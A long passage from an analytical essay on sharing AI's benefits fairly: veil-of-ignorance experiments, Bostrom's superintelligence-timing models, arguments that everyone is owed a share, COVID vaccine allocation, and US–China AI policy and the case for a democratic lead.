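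Participants then received a new field at random and chose again, this time knowing where they stood. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and stood to lose from that principle. In study 2, 66% of them kept to it if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had not. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and then drew a poor field abandoned that principle, whether they had first chosen behind the veil (29% kept to it) or not (33%). This is some evidence that people can accept a rule that favours the worst-off even when it no longer favours them. However, the second choice was hypothetical, and participants could earn at most £1.50 from the harvest.

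A person behind the veil might choose to help the worst-off out of caution, in case they turn out to be one of them. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in what they chose, against 6.5% for their attitude to risk. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of fairness, because participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair. The risk measure, by contrast, came from a general questionnaire unrelated to the task. Study 4 is harder to explain by fairness, because people behind the veil still tended to favour the worst-off when they knew that the other players were bots.

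In Study 5, participants saw the same bar charts of who would get what, but without the words "most disadvantaged", and the veil no longer had a clear effect on their choice. The study had only 196 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, a public consultation that used this method might get different answers depending on how the organisers described the options.

Even taken at face value, the studies don't show which of the five rules people prefer, because participants had only two options and couldn't vote for a floor, equal shares or a gain for everyone. Preferring plan B to plan D shows only that a person's ε is above about 0.9, not whether they would reject D if the only alternative were to do nothing. Experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, offered more choices and found support for a mixture in which everyone is sure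 of a minimum and the total is as large as possible above it. With a floor of 2, the best plan under that mixture would be D with the transfers to the two poorest groups.

Reasoning behind the veil doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off either. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that it made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The two findings may be compatible, because when lives are at stake, saving more people gives someone behind the veil the best odds of surviving, and whoever dies is equally badly off under either choice. But they suggest that what people choose behind the veil depends on the kind of decision, and a promise about AI covers many kinds.

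The researchers acknowledge much of this. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, they call the work a proof of concept. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), they note that they tested one harvesting scenario and say it would be good to see whether the results hold across regions and cultures. Earlier veil studies took place in India, Sweden and the United States. A UK sample can't show what all of humanity would choose, and even a worldwide majority for a rule wouldn't prove that the rule was right.

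### People not yet born

The four players in the harvesting game all existed already, unlike a child who will be born in 2050. Most people would agree that such a child counts for something, and that poisoning her water now would wrong her. It is much less clear whether anything is lost if people who could have lived never do. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists loses nothing. On an "impersonal" view, good lives make the world better, so preventing billions of them would be a great loss.

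The main objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose governments rush to build AI and this damages the climate that people inherit in 2150. The rush also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so none of those people would have existed if governments had gone slowly. On a strict person-affecting view, the rush made none of them worse off, provided their lives are worth living. Many people find this hard to accept. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* goes further and argues that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. On many views that accept this requirement, the prospect of happy future generations is an extra reason to avoid extinction.

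The disagreement strongly affects how fast to develop superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting side and counts only people alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If the alternative is never to build it, building it raises their life expectancy whenever the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to one in three.

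His next model allows for waiting while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (0.025), m₁ the rate after success (about 0.0007), p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is 20% today and falls by a fifth each year, r is 0.223 and the best wait is about 3.2 years. At that point the risk is still almost 10%. Waiting one more year would cut it by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of the people alive would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

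Now suppose that a second planner agrees with the first on every fact about AI but cares only about whether humanity survives, because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. Ordinary deaths during the wait no longer affect the sum, and the only reason to launch sooner is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the other numbers stay the same, the best wait is about 17 years, and the risk at launch is under half a percent. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 870 million people would die in the extra 14 years.

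The 17 years depend on safety improving at a steady pace, which Bostrom doubts, and on the size of other dangers. If the chance that something else destroys humanity were 1% a year, the best wait would be about seven years. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and tends to increase it otherwise. Counting future people therefore usually favours caution, but not unlimited caution. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, while people who valued only their own survival should accept a higher risk.

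A planner who includes future people also has to decide whether a benefit counts for less because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, helping one person today counts as much as helping 19 people by the same amount a century from now. Choosing a discount rate can therefore be a decision about who counts, even though it looks technical.

In Bostrom's analysis, giving extra weight to the worse off shortens the wait before launching superintelligence, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble and may not live to see a later launch. This result depends on what counts as badly off. If it means having few years left, the extra weight goes to the old, who gain from speed, but if it means not yet having had a full life of about seventy years, the weight goes to the young, who gain from caution. Bostrom rejects the second view, partly because it is based on what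 old age is like now, and superintelligence might restore people's health. He also considers people who value a tenth extra century of life less than the first, using the same family of curves as Atkinson. This lengthens the wait, because people become less willing to risk the years they already have.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, when researchers can study the real system. People who agree about who counts can still disagree about when to pause. In the benchmark model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month of delay is worth most at the start of a period of rapid progress. Its value turns negative after about 16 months, because by then it is too dangerous to stay with the existing model. That can reverse if stronger models make safety research productive enough.

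In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance he had stressed for years, and that acknowledging the omission doesn't relieve him of responsibility for what he chose to publish first. Häggström also argues that the model ignores what living people want. Many of them care whether humanity continues, and he expects that most would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a small risk of human extinction. This second objection applies even if only existing people count.

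Bostrom answered some of this. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had planned to cover the impersonal view too but left it out for length. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he wouldn't call the person-affecting stance correct all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend much less on distant generations than on people alive now. Critics there replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. That seems right, so the 97% figure is of little use in deciding what a government should accept.

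The model also gives the same score to a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 800 million people. Bostrom notes that its probability of catastrophe could stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. Someone who cares about equal chances might prefer the 10% risk, since everyone faces the same danger, while someone who cares about future generations would prefer the certain deaths, because the survivors could have children.

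Haggstrom accepts that requiring the consent of every person on Earth would amount to a ban on building superintelligence, so he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds it. A majority could still impose the risk on a minority who refused it, and people who aren't yet born would have no vote.

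## Judging whether everyone is owed a share

A rule for adding up gains can rank outcomes, but it doesn't settle whether a person who ends up with nothing has a complaint against anyone. Suppose a company's AI tutor never reaches a village in Chad. The company may just have been less generous than it could have been, or it may have withheld something the villagers had a right to. The difference matters because a company can stop giving at any time unless it owes what it gives.

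Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that the villagers do have a right to something. Both are philosophers at Google DeepMind but state that the views are their own.

### The claim, the forceps and the seat belt

Their "Central Claim" is that the world as a whole owns advanced technologies in the sense that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially" from them. "Everyone" includes people who contributed nothing directly. "Materially" means that a person must be in a position to enjoy some good or service. She could use the technology herself, gain from it through a clinic or a school, or receive part of the money it makes. An opportunity alone is not enough, so the "opportunity for a meaningful share" that Altman and Pachocki offer would not satisfy the claim until it led to a material benefit.

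A technology counts as advanced if it could profoundly change many aspects of life and create enormous value. Other considerations can outweigh the claim to a share of its benefits, and the claim allows inventors to earn more than other people, since it rules out only a moral right to exclusive benefit. It is separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed or to protection from its risks, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have those rights too.

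Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business. A Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, independently invented a similar device and published it in 1723, and within a decade forceps were becoming standard. By contrast, after Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt at Volvo in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

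The examples show how much an inventor's choice can matter, but they support the Central Claim less directly than they seem to. Neither invention changed many aspects of life, so neither clearly counts as advanced under the paper's definition. Volvo's decision also helped only people who travelled in cars. It is evidence that a company can give up exclusive control and stay in business, but it doesn't establish that everyone had a claim to the belt.

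Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that people who control advanced technology should make sure others benefit from it. They rely on the five together, since they concede that none settles the matter alone.

| Argument | Premises | Who has a claim, on their account | Does it stop once basic needs are met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone has a right to essential goods, and technology is necessary for providing them or the best realistic means | People whose basic rights are unmet | Yes |
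| Global benefit | People ought to do something extraordinarily good if it costs them little, and developers often can | Everyone | No |
| Birthplace | Being worse off through no fault of one's own is unfair, and birthplace and technology both shape life chances | Everyone | No, though it weakens as chances become more equal |
| Shared knowledge | Inventors draw on knowledge that people everywhere built and sustain, and owe a fair return | Everyone, since nearly everyone contributes | No |
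| World economy | A coercive world economy should be just and isn't, so people with the power to repair it should help | Everyone subject to it | No, though it would end if the economy became just |

### Rights to essential goods

The human rights argument starts from a short list of rights, such as food, health, education and shelter. If a single drug can stop an epidemic, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that people's need for it overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. They concede that AI is not yet necessary in this way for most purposes, so they argue only that technology is often the best feasible means of fulfilling these rights. Foreign aid comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades, whereas mobile phones have supported incomes, schooling and public health in poor countries without these problems.

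The evidence about phones doesn't show that AI is also the best means. A district without a clinic may need nurses more than it needs an AI adviser. In that case, under this argument, its people have a claim to nurses, and perhaps to a developer's money to help pay for them, but not to AI.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the claim ends once everyone's rights are met, but add that those rights can expand. What counts as a minimally decent life depends on when a person lives. If AI made accurate diagnosis very cheap, a government that left people without it would violate their rights, even if nobody could have provided it forty years earlier.

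Even so, the argument doesn't support giving anything extra to a comfortable family in Toronto. Its great advantage is that sceptics about global justice accept something like it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who rejects worldwide principles of distributive justice, still thinks we owe "some minimal concern" to people threatened with starvation or preventable early death.

### The right to science in law

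Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, contains a right that resembles the Central Claim. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development. Soviet delegates wanted to add that science should serve peace. The second paragraph protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, including scientific authors, so the drafters recognised creators' claims as well as the public's.

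The Declaration has great political authority, but it is not a treaty and does not by itself legally bind states. Most countries have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), which does bind them. Its Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. States must realise this right progressively, as far as their resources allow. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it.

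Only states are parties to the Covenant, so a company has to share its technology only if national law requires it. The villagers in Chad couldn't use Article 27 to sue OpenAI, but they could ask their own government what it had done to bring them the benefits of science. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant could ask as well. The legal right is weaker against companies than the Central Claim, but it covers all of science, not just technologies that transform many aspects of life.

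### Great good at a modest cost

The second argument is about beneficence. Some philosophers think that people must always do whatever produces the best overall outcome, which would require developers to spread the gains from AI as far as they could. Because many people find that too demanding, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely instead on a milder principle that someone who can do extraordinary good with little sacrifice ought to do it.

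Critics can reply that advanced AI takes a great deal of money and effort to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be judged relative to the gain, but this makes the milder principle nearly as demanding as the one it replaced. Suppose a billion people can't afford an AI service that costs $4 per person a year to run. Serving them would cost $4 billion a year, a tenth of the profits of a company that earns $40 billion and four times the profits of a company that earns $1 billion. The cost could be minor in both cases compared with what a billion people might gain, and the smaller company would then have to bankrupt itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add, correctly, that morality can sometimes impose substantial costs, but people who accepted the principle because it required little haven't agreed to bear them.

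A better reply separates the cost of inventing something from the cost of sharing it. Volvo had already designed its seat belt, so sharing the design meant forgoing royalties. This works less well for AI, because every answer uses chips and electricity. Investors may also put less money into the next technology if they expect to have to share this one.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the argument fully general, and it does apply to every kind of benefit, but it is less clear that it gives each person a claim. If reaching the last 100 million people would cost $200 each, a developer who wanted to do the most good with that $20 billion might spend it on vaccines for people who were easier to reach. The last 100 million could then get nothing, even though the developer had counted them in the calculation.

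### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. In a country where output per person is below $1,000 a year, it is almost impossible to earn what would be an average income in a rich country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine such facts with a common intuition about fairness, that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

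A sceptic might ask why the remedy should be technology when money would also improve children's chances. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that electricity and other general-purpose technologies strongly influenced which countries prospered, and that large transfers of money aren't happening. The second reason is weak, because a developer who can share technology can usually share money too. But the objection does little to weaken the Central Claim, since the material benefits it covers include a share of the proceeds.

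Another sceptic might accept that the birth lottery is unfair but deny that this obliges anyone to act. On this view, a person who has wronged nobody has no duty to repair others' bad luck. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that defenders of fairness may "simply dig in and hold the line", which restates the disagreement. They also say that justice can have several grounds, and they use the argument about the world economy to support another one.

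Fairness also supports a different distribution from the one the Central Claim requires. Of the four plans compared in the previous section, Plan C raised everyone's income by 10% and Plan B doubled the poorest group's income. Plan C benefits everyone materially, but someone who objects to the luck of birth should prefer Plan B, because people with good luck have nothing to be compensated for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the argument applies to everyone. It may give people with good luck a responsibility to help, but it is hard to see how it gives them a claim to a share.

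### A shared stock of knowledge

Modern AI depends on logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, on publicly funded research and on vast amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that science serves a common purpose across generations, and that people who take from it should also contribute. They also conclude that miners, teachers, taxpayers and transport workers keep science going today, and that each of them should get a fair return.

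Robert Nozick attacked this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined that 364 of your neighbours each take a day to entertain the neighbourhood over a public address system they have set up, and that you have sometimes opened your window to listen. He argued that you don't have to take a turn when your day comes, especially if you would rather have given up all the entertainment than lose the day. He also argued that someone can't throw books into your house and then demand payment. He concluded that benefits from long-forgotten people don't create a "general floating debt" that today's society can collect.

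Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers seek out knowledge and process it on an industrial scale to make money, unlike someone who passively hears music through a window. They also point out that Nozick was mainly discussing whether people may enforce such a debt. It could be unfair not to contribute even if nobody had the right to compel you.

The first reply handles the examples of the books and the loudspeakers, but it doesn't settle who is owed the debt. Leibniz can no longer be repaid, and a farmer in Chad isn't his heir. If the debt is to science as a practice, a developer could meet it by publishing research and funding schools, which wouldn't give everyone a material benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would prefer developers to reinvest their returns more widely, in the health and education of people who will continue the work. That is a good way to support science, but it doesn't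 show that each person is owed a share.

Living contributors have stronger claims. A writer whose books helped to train a model, or a miner on very low pay, could say exactly what was taken. But these claims vary in size, and some people have none. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider young children and inhabitants of remote islands, who may have contributed nothing. They reply that nobody can trace every contribution, so sharing with everyone is the best practical way to pay those who did contribute. This justifies a universal payment as a convenient approximation, and people who contributed nothing would benefit without being owed anything.

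### An unjust world economy

Many people think a state must distribute wealth fairly among its citizens because it makes them cooperate under laws they can't easily escape. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy is now similar, because people depend on each other through trade, governments enforce the rules with sanctions, and nobody can really opt out. They also argue that its rules are unfair. For example, rich countries protect their own industries while pressing poorer countries to open their markets, and whoever seizes control of a state can sell its oil as if it were theirs.

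Nagel's essay *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) offers a principled reason to limit distributive justice to fellow citizens. A state coerces its citizens, but it also makes laws in their name and expects them to accept those laws as their own, so it must justify to them any inequalities the laws produce. Freeman contrasts this with two other accounts of why distributive justice is domestic. One says it applies only to people subject to the same coercive laws, and the other says citizens and residents owe it to each other because together they provide the conditions each of them needs. Trade sanctions and global supply chains are plausible objections to both of those accounts, but they are weaker objections to Nagel's, because no global authority claims to make trade rules in the name of a Chadian farmer.

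Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, deny that we must owe people in other countries either humanitarian aid alone or everything that citizens owe one another. They argue that international bodies such as the World Trade Organization can create duties in between. This seems right, but a duty to include poor countries fairly in trade rules falls short of a duty to give every person a benefit from AI.

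John Rawls, whose veil of ignorance appeared earlier, also declined to extend his domestic principles to the world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he proposed a duty to help other societies only until they have the conditions for just or decent institutions. Kamminga notes that even this seems to ask rich countries to do much more than they do now. Rawls gave the example of two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second.

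A country that had chosen not to build AI could be in the pastoral country's position. The argument's weak point is that people may inherit a choice they never made. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could say that a child in the pastoral country is poorer through no fault of her own, and Rawls would have to reply that children in a decent society have no complaint about what other countries have. *Global justice without end?* (2005) takes a middle position, accepting that assistance should have a cut-off but placing it higher, at the point where a society secures an adequate standard of living for its people.

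The more persuasive version of the argument doesn't depend on any of this. Pogge (2005), in *Real World Justice*, argues that citizens of rich countries wrongly see severe poverty as a matter of assistance, when their governments imposed an economic order that helps to cause it. If so, they have a duty to stop doing harm, and most people accept that this duty applies across borders. But they owe it only to the people the order has harmed, so someone who has done well out of globalisation would have no claim. The size of the duty also depends on how much of the poverty the order caused, which economists dispute.

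### What inventors and investors can claim

The theory of property in Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) is the most direct challenge to a universal share. Nozick accepted that a person may not acquire something in a way that leaves others worse off than if nobody had owned it, unless he compensates them. Someone with the only water hole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because others can still buy the chemicals and so have no less than before. A translator who loses work to an AI system would have no claim either, because Nozick didn't count losses from competition.

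By this standard the Chamberlens violated nobody's rights. They took nothing from the women who died, who would have had no forceps anyway. Nozick would have objected only if the family had tried to stop Palfijn from using his own invention, since he thought independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they make. He also suggested limiting patents to roughly the time it would have taken someone else to find the same thing. Judging by Palfijn's date, that would have given the Chamberlens about a century. People who find this conclusion monstrous have a strong reason to reject Nozick's view that property rights settle the matter, while others may think the family acted badly but had a right to do so.

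Other critics of a universal share can appeal to risk. Nozick valued private property partly because it lets people try new ideas without first persuading a committee, and lets them decide which risks to bear. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on a new technology and only one succeeds, earning $150 billion. That company may seem able to give away $70 billion and still do very well. But investors as a group would then have spent $100 billion and got back $80 billion, and they might not invest again. Anyone setting a fair share should therefore include the failed companies' losses in the calculation.

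Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of this, including larger returns for larger contributions and the idea that effort can create an entitlement. But they question how one person's labour could oblige everyone else to respect an exclusive right, particularly when many people helped. Some defenders of free markets doubt exclusive rights in ideas for another reason. *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?* (1990) contrasts ideas, which people can use an indefinite number of times, with trees and land, which are scarce. A patent therefore stops people from using something that would not run out. This objection applies to a published method for training a model, but less to a chatbot, which needs scarce computing power for every user.

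An opponent could also accept the Central Claim and say that markets already satisfy it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. But consumers can gain a lot on average while people without electricity or money gain nothing, and the Central Claim concerns each person.

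The argument that best fits the word "everyone" may be one that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list but don't expand on. Developing AI may expose people everywhere to danger, and those who create the danger may owe them compensation. This argument covers billionaires as well as farmers, and it doesn't limit compensation to basic needs. It should also appeal to people who agree with Nozick that those who leave others worse off should compensate them. But it would give people payment for a risk, not a share of the gains, and a developer could try to avoid paying by showing that its work had made people safer overall. Payment also couldn't compensate for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

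### How much, by what route and from whom

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that, in a world like the present one, "something significant is owed to all" in almost all cases. The five arguments support this best for very poor people, who have claims under nearly all of them. For people who are already well off, the case rests mostly on beneficence and shared knowledge, and it is hard to show from either that each person has a claim.

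They don't propose an amount or say how to weigh the considerations that affect it, which include unmet rights, the size of the possible benefit, contributions to the technology and whether others are doing their part. Suppose AI companies set aside $100 billion a year. Divided equally among about 8 billion people, that is $12.50 each per year. Divided among the one in ten who live on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, it is about $125 each, more than a tenth of what they live on. The argument from shared knowledge favours something closer to equal payments, while the arguments from rights and birthplace favour giving the money to the poorest. Accepting all five arguments therefore doesn't settle how to divide the money or whether $12.50 is a significant amount.

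Free access, subsidies, ordinary sales at affordable prices and public services could all satisfy the claim that everyone is owed a share. So could the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone would be enough for transformative AI, partly because many places lack the infrastructure to run it.

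There are two views on who owes people a share of the benefit. On the first, each state has the primary duty to its own residents, and if it fails, the duty passes to others able to help. On the second, everyone has the duty directly, with some freedom over how to fulfil it, and those well placed to help may have to do more when others do nothing. On either view, a company's responsibility depends on what governments do, so it can't be fixed in advance.

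None of this amounts to a target, because a Google DeepMind executive could endorse every argument in the paper without committing the company to a particular payment. That doesn't count against the arguments, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say they are describing an outcome to aim for, not how to reach it. But they assign responsibility to "technologists", a term that covers investors and policymakers as well as engineers and company leaders, and each group could reasonably expect another to pay.

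## Setting universal benefit against national interest

Even people who think AI companies owe everyone a share may expect a government to put its own citizens first. Most philosophers who write about global justice accept giving some extra weight to the interests of one's own country. Governments now promise both to lead in AI and to benefit humanity, and whether they can do both depends on why they want to lead.

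### What the lead is for

Suppose a government controls an AI model that designs new antibiotics, and keeps it at home for a year. If it believes that careful testing at home is the quickest way to get safe drugs to everyone, national advantage is a means to universal benefit. If it wants its own hospitals to have the drugs first and plans to sell them abroad afterwards, it is putting its own country first, which many people would accept within limits. If it wants other countries to go without because their need gives it bargaining power, national advantage conflicts with universal benefit.

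Foreign patients wait a year in all three cases, so the delay doesn't show the government's motive. The motive would be clearer from whether the government objected to foreigners having the drugs when its own people would lose nothing. A government that treats other countries as rivals would have reason to object, because it gains from the gap in access, while one that only puts its own citizens first would not.

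| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The government says how large a lead it needs and what it will do with it, and people abroad gain as a result | It keeps extending the lead after reaching that size, or rejects an easier way to get the same gains |
| Priority within limits | It publishes how much it will reserve and until when, and releases the rest on time | It reserves more than its people can use, or harms people abroad to get it |
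| Rival | It restricts things that have no military use, or accepts losses at home to keep others behind | It lets others catch up when this costs its people nothing |

A government can take different positions on different technologies. Rivalry over missiles is normal because military strength is relative, but it would be hard to defend over antibiotics. AI is difficult because the same model may help develop both.

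### COVID-19 vaccines

Governments faced a similar choice in 2020 over COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX was a joint scheme run by the World Health Organization, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI to buy vaccines for countries at every level of income. Its target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, which its planners thought would protect health workers and the people at highest risk. In September 2021 it cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion, but it delivered fewer than 1 billion by the deadline. The billionth dose arrived in Rwanda on 15 January 2022, and it took until the end of 2023 to deliver nearly 2 billion.

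Richer states had ordered first. In May 2020 the United States ordered at least 300 million doses of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, two weeks before COVAX opened its fund for poorer countries. Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins University counted advance orders for 7.48 billion doses as of mid-November 2020, before any Western country had authorised a vaccine. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had ordered 51% of those doses, more than six times as many per person as everyone else.

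The early orders had a good justification. They gave companies money to build factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and the whole world gained from the speed. A government that wanted one working vaccine also had to order several, as insurance. But the need for insurance doesn't explain why governments kept their places in the queue once several vaccines had succeeded. Japan, Australia and Canada had together reserved more than 1 billion doses for about 190 million people, and they could have given up their places as soon as trial results came in. Instead, many donations came late in 2021. That November, COVAX and African health bodies complained that most donated doses arrived with little notice and close to expiry.

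India also contributed to the shortfall. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021, when a surge in cases was killing large numbers of its people. India therefore had a stronger excuse than rich countries did, but the effect on health workers in Africa was the same.

COVAX set a target number of vaccine doses and a deadline, which is more than most promises about AI include, but no state was accountable for meeting the target. Governments could join the scheme and still compete with it for the same doses. A similar fund for AI would have the same weakness if its members could reserve most of the chips before it placed an order.

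### What governments have committed to

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It describes a race for "global dominance" and promises that victory will bring prosperity and security "for the American people". The administration also wants to export American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Foreigners can therefore gain, but as customers and allies. The plan doesn't specify how much they should receive or by when, so it seems to give Americans priority without stated limits.

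American export controls are closer to rivalry, because they are meant to hold another country back. They stop companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The official justification is military. But in December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Officials argued that such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The sales may be good for the United States, but they don't fit well with the view that a Chinese government with powerful AI would endanger everyone.

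Other American policy in 2026 has been tougher on China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a White House memo against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. A House committee unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Kumari (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* that Trump opposes calls to slow down and says that "whoever wins AI wins".

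China's official language is much closer to universal benefit. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, the government says that AI can be "an international public good that benefits humanity" and offers poorer countries help with infrastructure and training. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. But China also has a 2017 national plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The two aims are compatible if China shares what it develops. Outsiders could test this by checking who pays for the proposed organisation, who votes in it, and whether a member that criticises China keeps its benefits. One discouraging early sign is that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly, according to Anthropic, which competes with them.

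National interest and universal benefit largely coincide for lower-income states, because their citizens are the most likely to miss out on the benefits of AI. Many of these states have pursued both through the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue open to every member state. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised global governance of AI.

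India hosted a summit in February 2026 under the motto "welfare for all, happiness for all". More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. Among other initiatives, the declaration welcomed a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which covers access to basic resources such as computing power. A government could endorse the declaration without changing its budget or export rules, which helps explain why rivals like the United States and China both did.

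### The argument for a democratic lead

The most developed attempt to reconcile national advantage with universal benefit is the argument that everyone is better off if democracies lead. Anthropic makes it at length, and its chief executive Dario Amodei has done so in several essays. It depends on six premises:

1. Whoever leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage.
2. An authoritarian government would use that advantage for repression at home and abroad.
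3. Democracies would use it better, and would remain democracies while they had it.
4. A lead gives them time to make AI safe, which a close race would not.
5. They can get a large enough lead at an acceptable cost.
6. The rest of the world would share in the gains.

Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could be as outmatched militarily as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. This last question is a problem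 for Amodei's argument because a government that expects to fall permanently behind may take greater risks before that happens.

The second premise has better evidence. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, and Anthropic argues that AI could remove that need. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and monitor communications on a large scale. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a *Current Affairs* essay, objects that a country's authoritarianism is an internal matter and doesn't make it a threat to others. The essay notes that Amodei himself concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

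That objection may weaken the case for treating China as a military enemy, but it has less force against a claim about all of humanity, which includes about 1.4 billion people in China. Their repression would count as a loss even if no other country suffered, but any gains they miss because of export controls count as losses too. In the future Anthropic hopes for, China doesn't get abilities like those of America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. If those models help doctors treat patients, Chinese patients will wait a year or two for the same help unless foreign companies sell them the resulting treatments.

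Defenders of the argument can't take the third premise for granted either, and Amodei doesn't. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. Among other things, he proposes that the United States ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk. Until Congress adopts such rules, the premise is partly a prediction about American politics. The harsher Current Affairs essay argues that Amodei is strengthening a military whose commander has recently invaded one country and is trying to starve another.

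### Whether a lead buys safety

The fourth premise is that a lead gives democracies time. Anthropic expects companies in a close race to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also says Chinese laboratories are less careful. In tests by a US government centre, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. This supports the claim that it matters who leads, but only on one measure and for one model.

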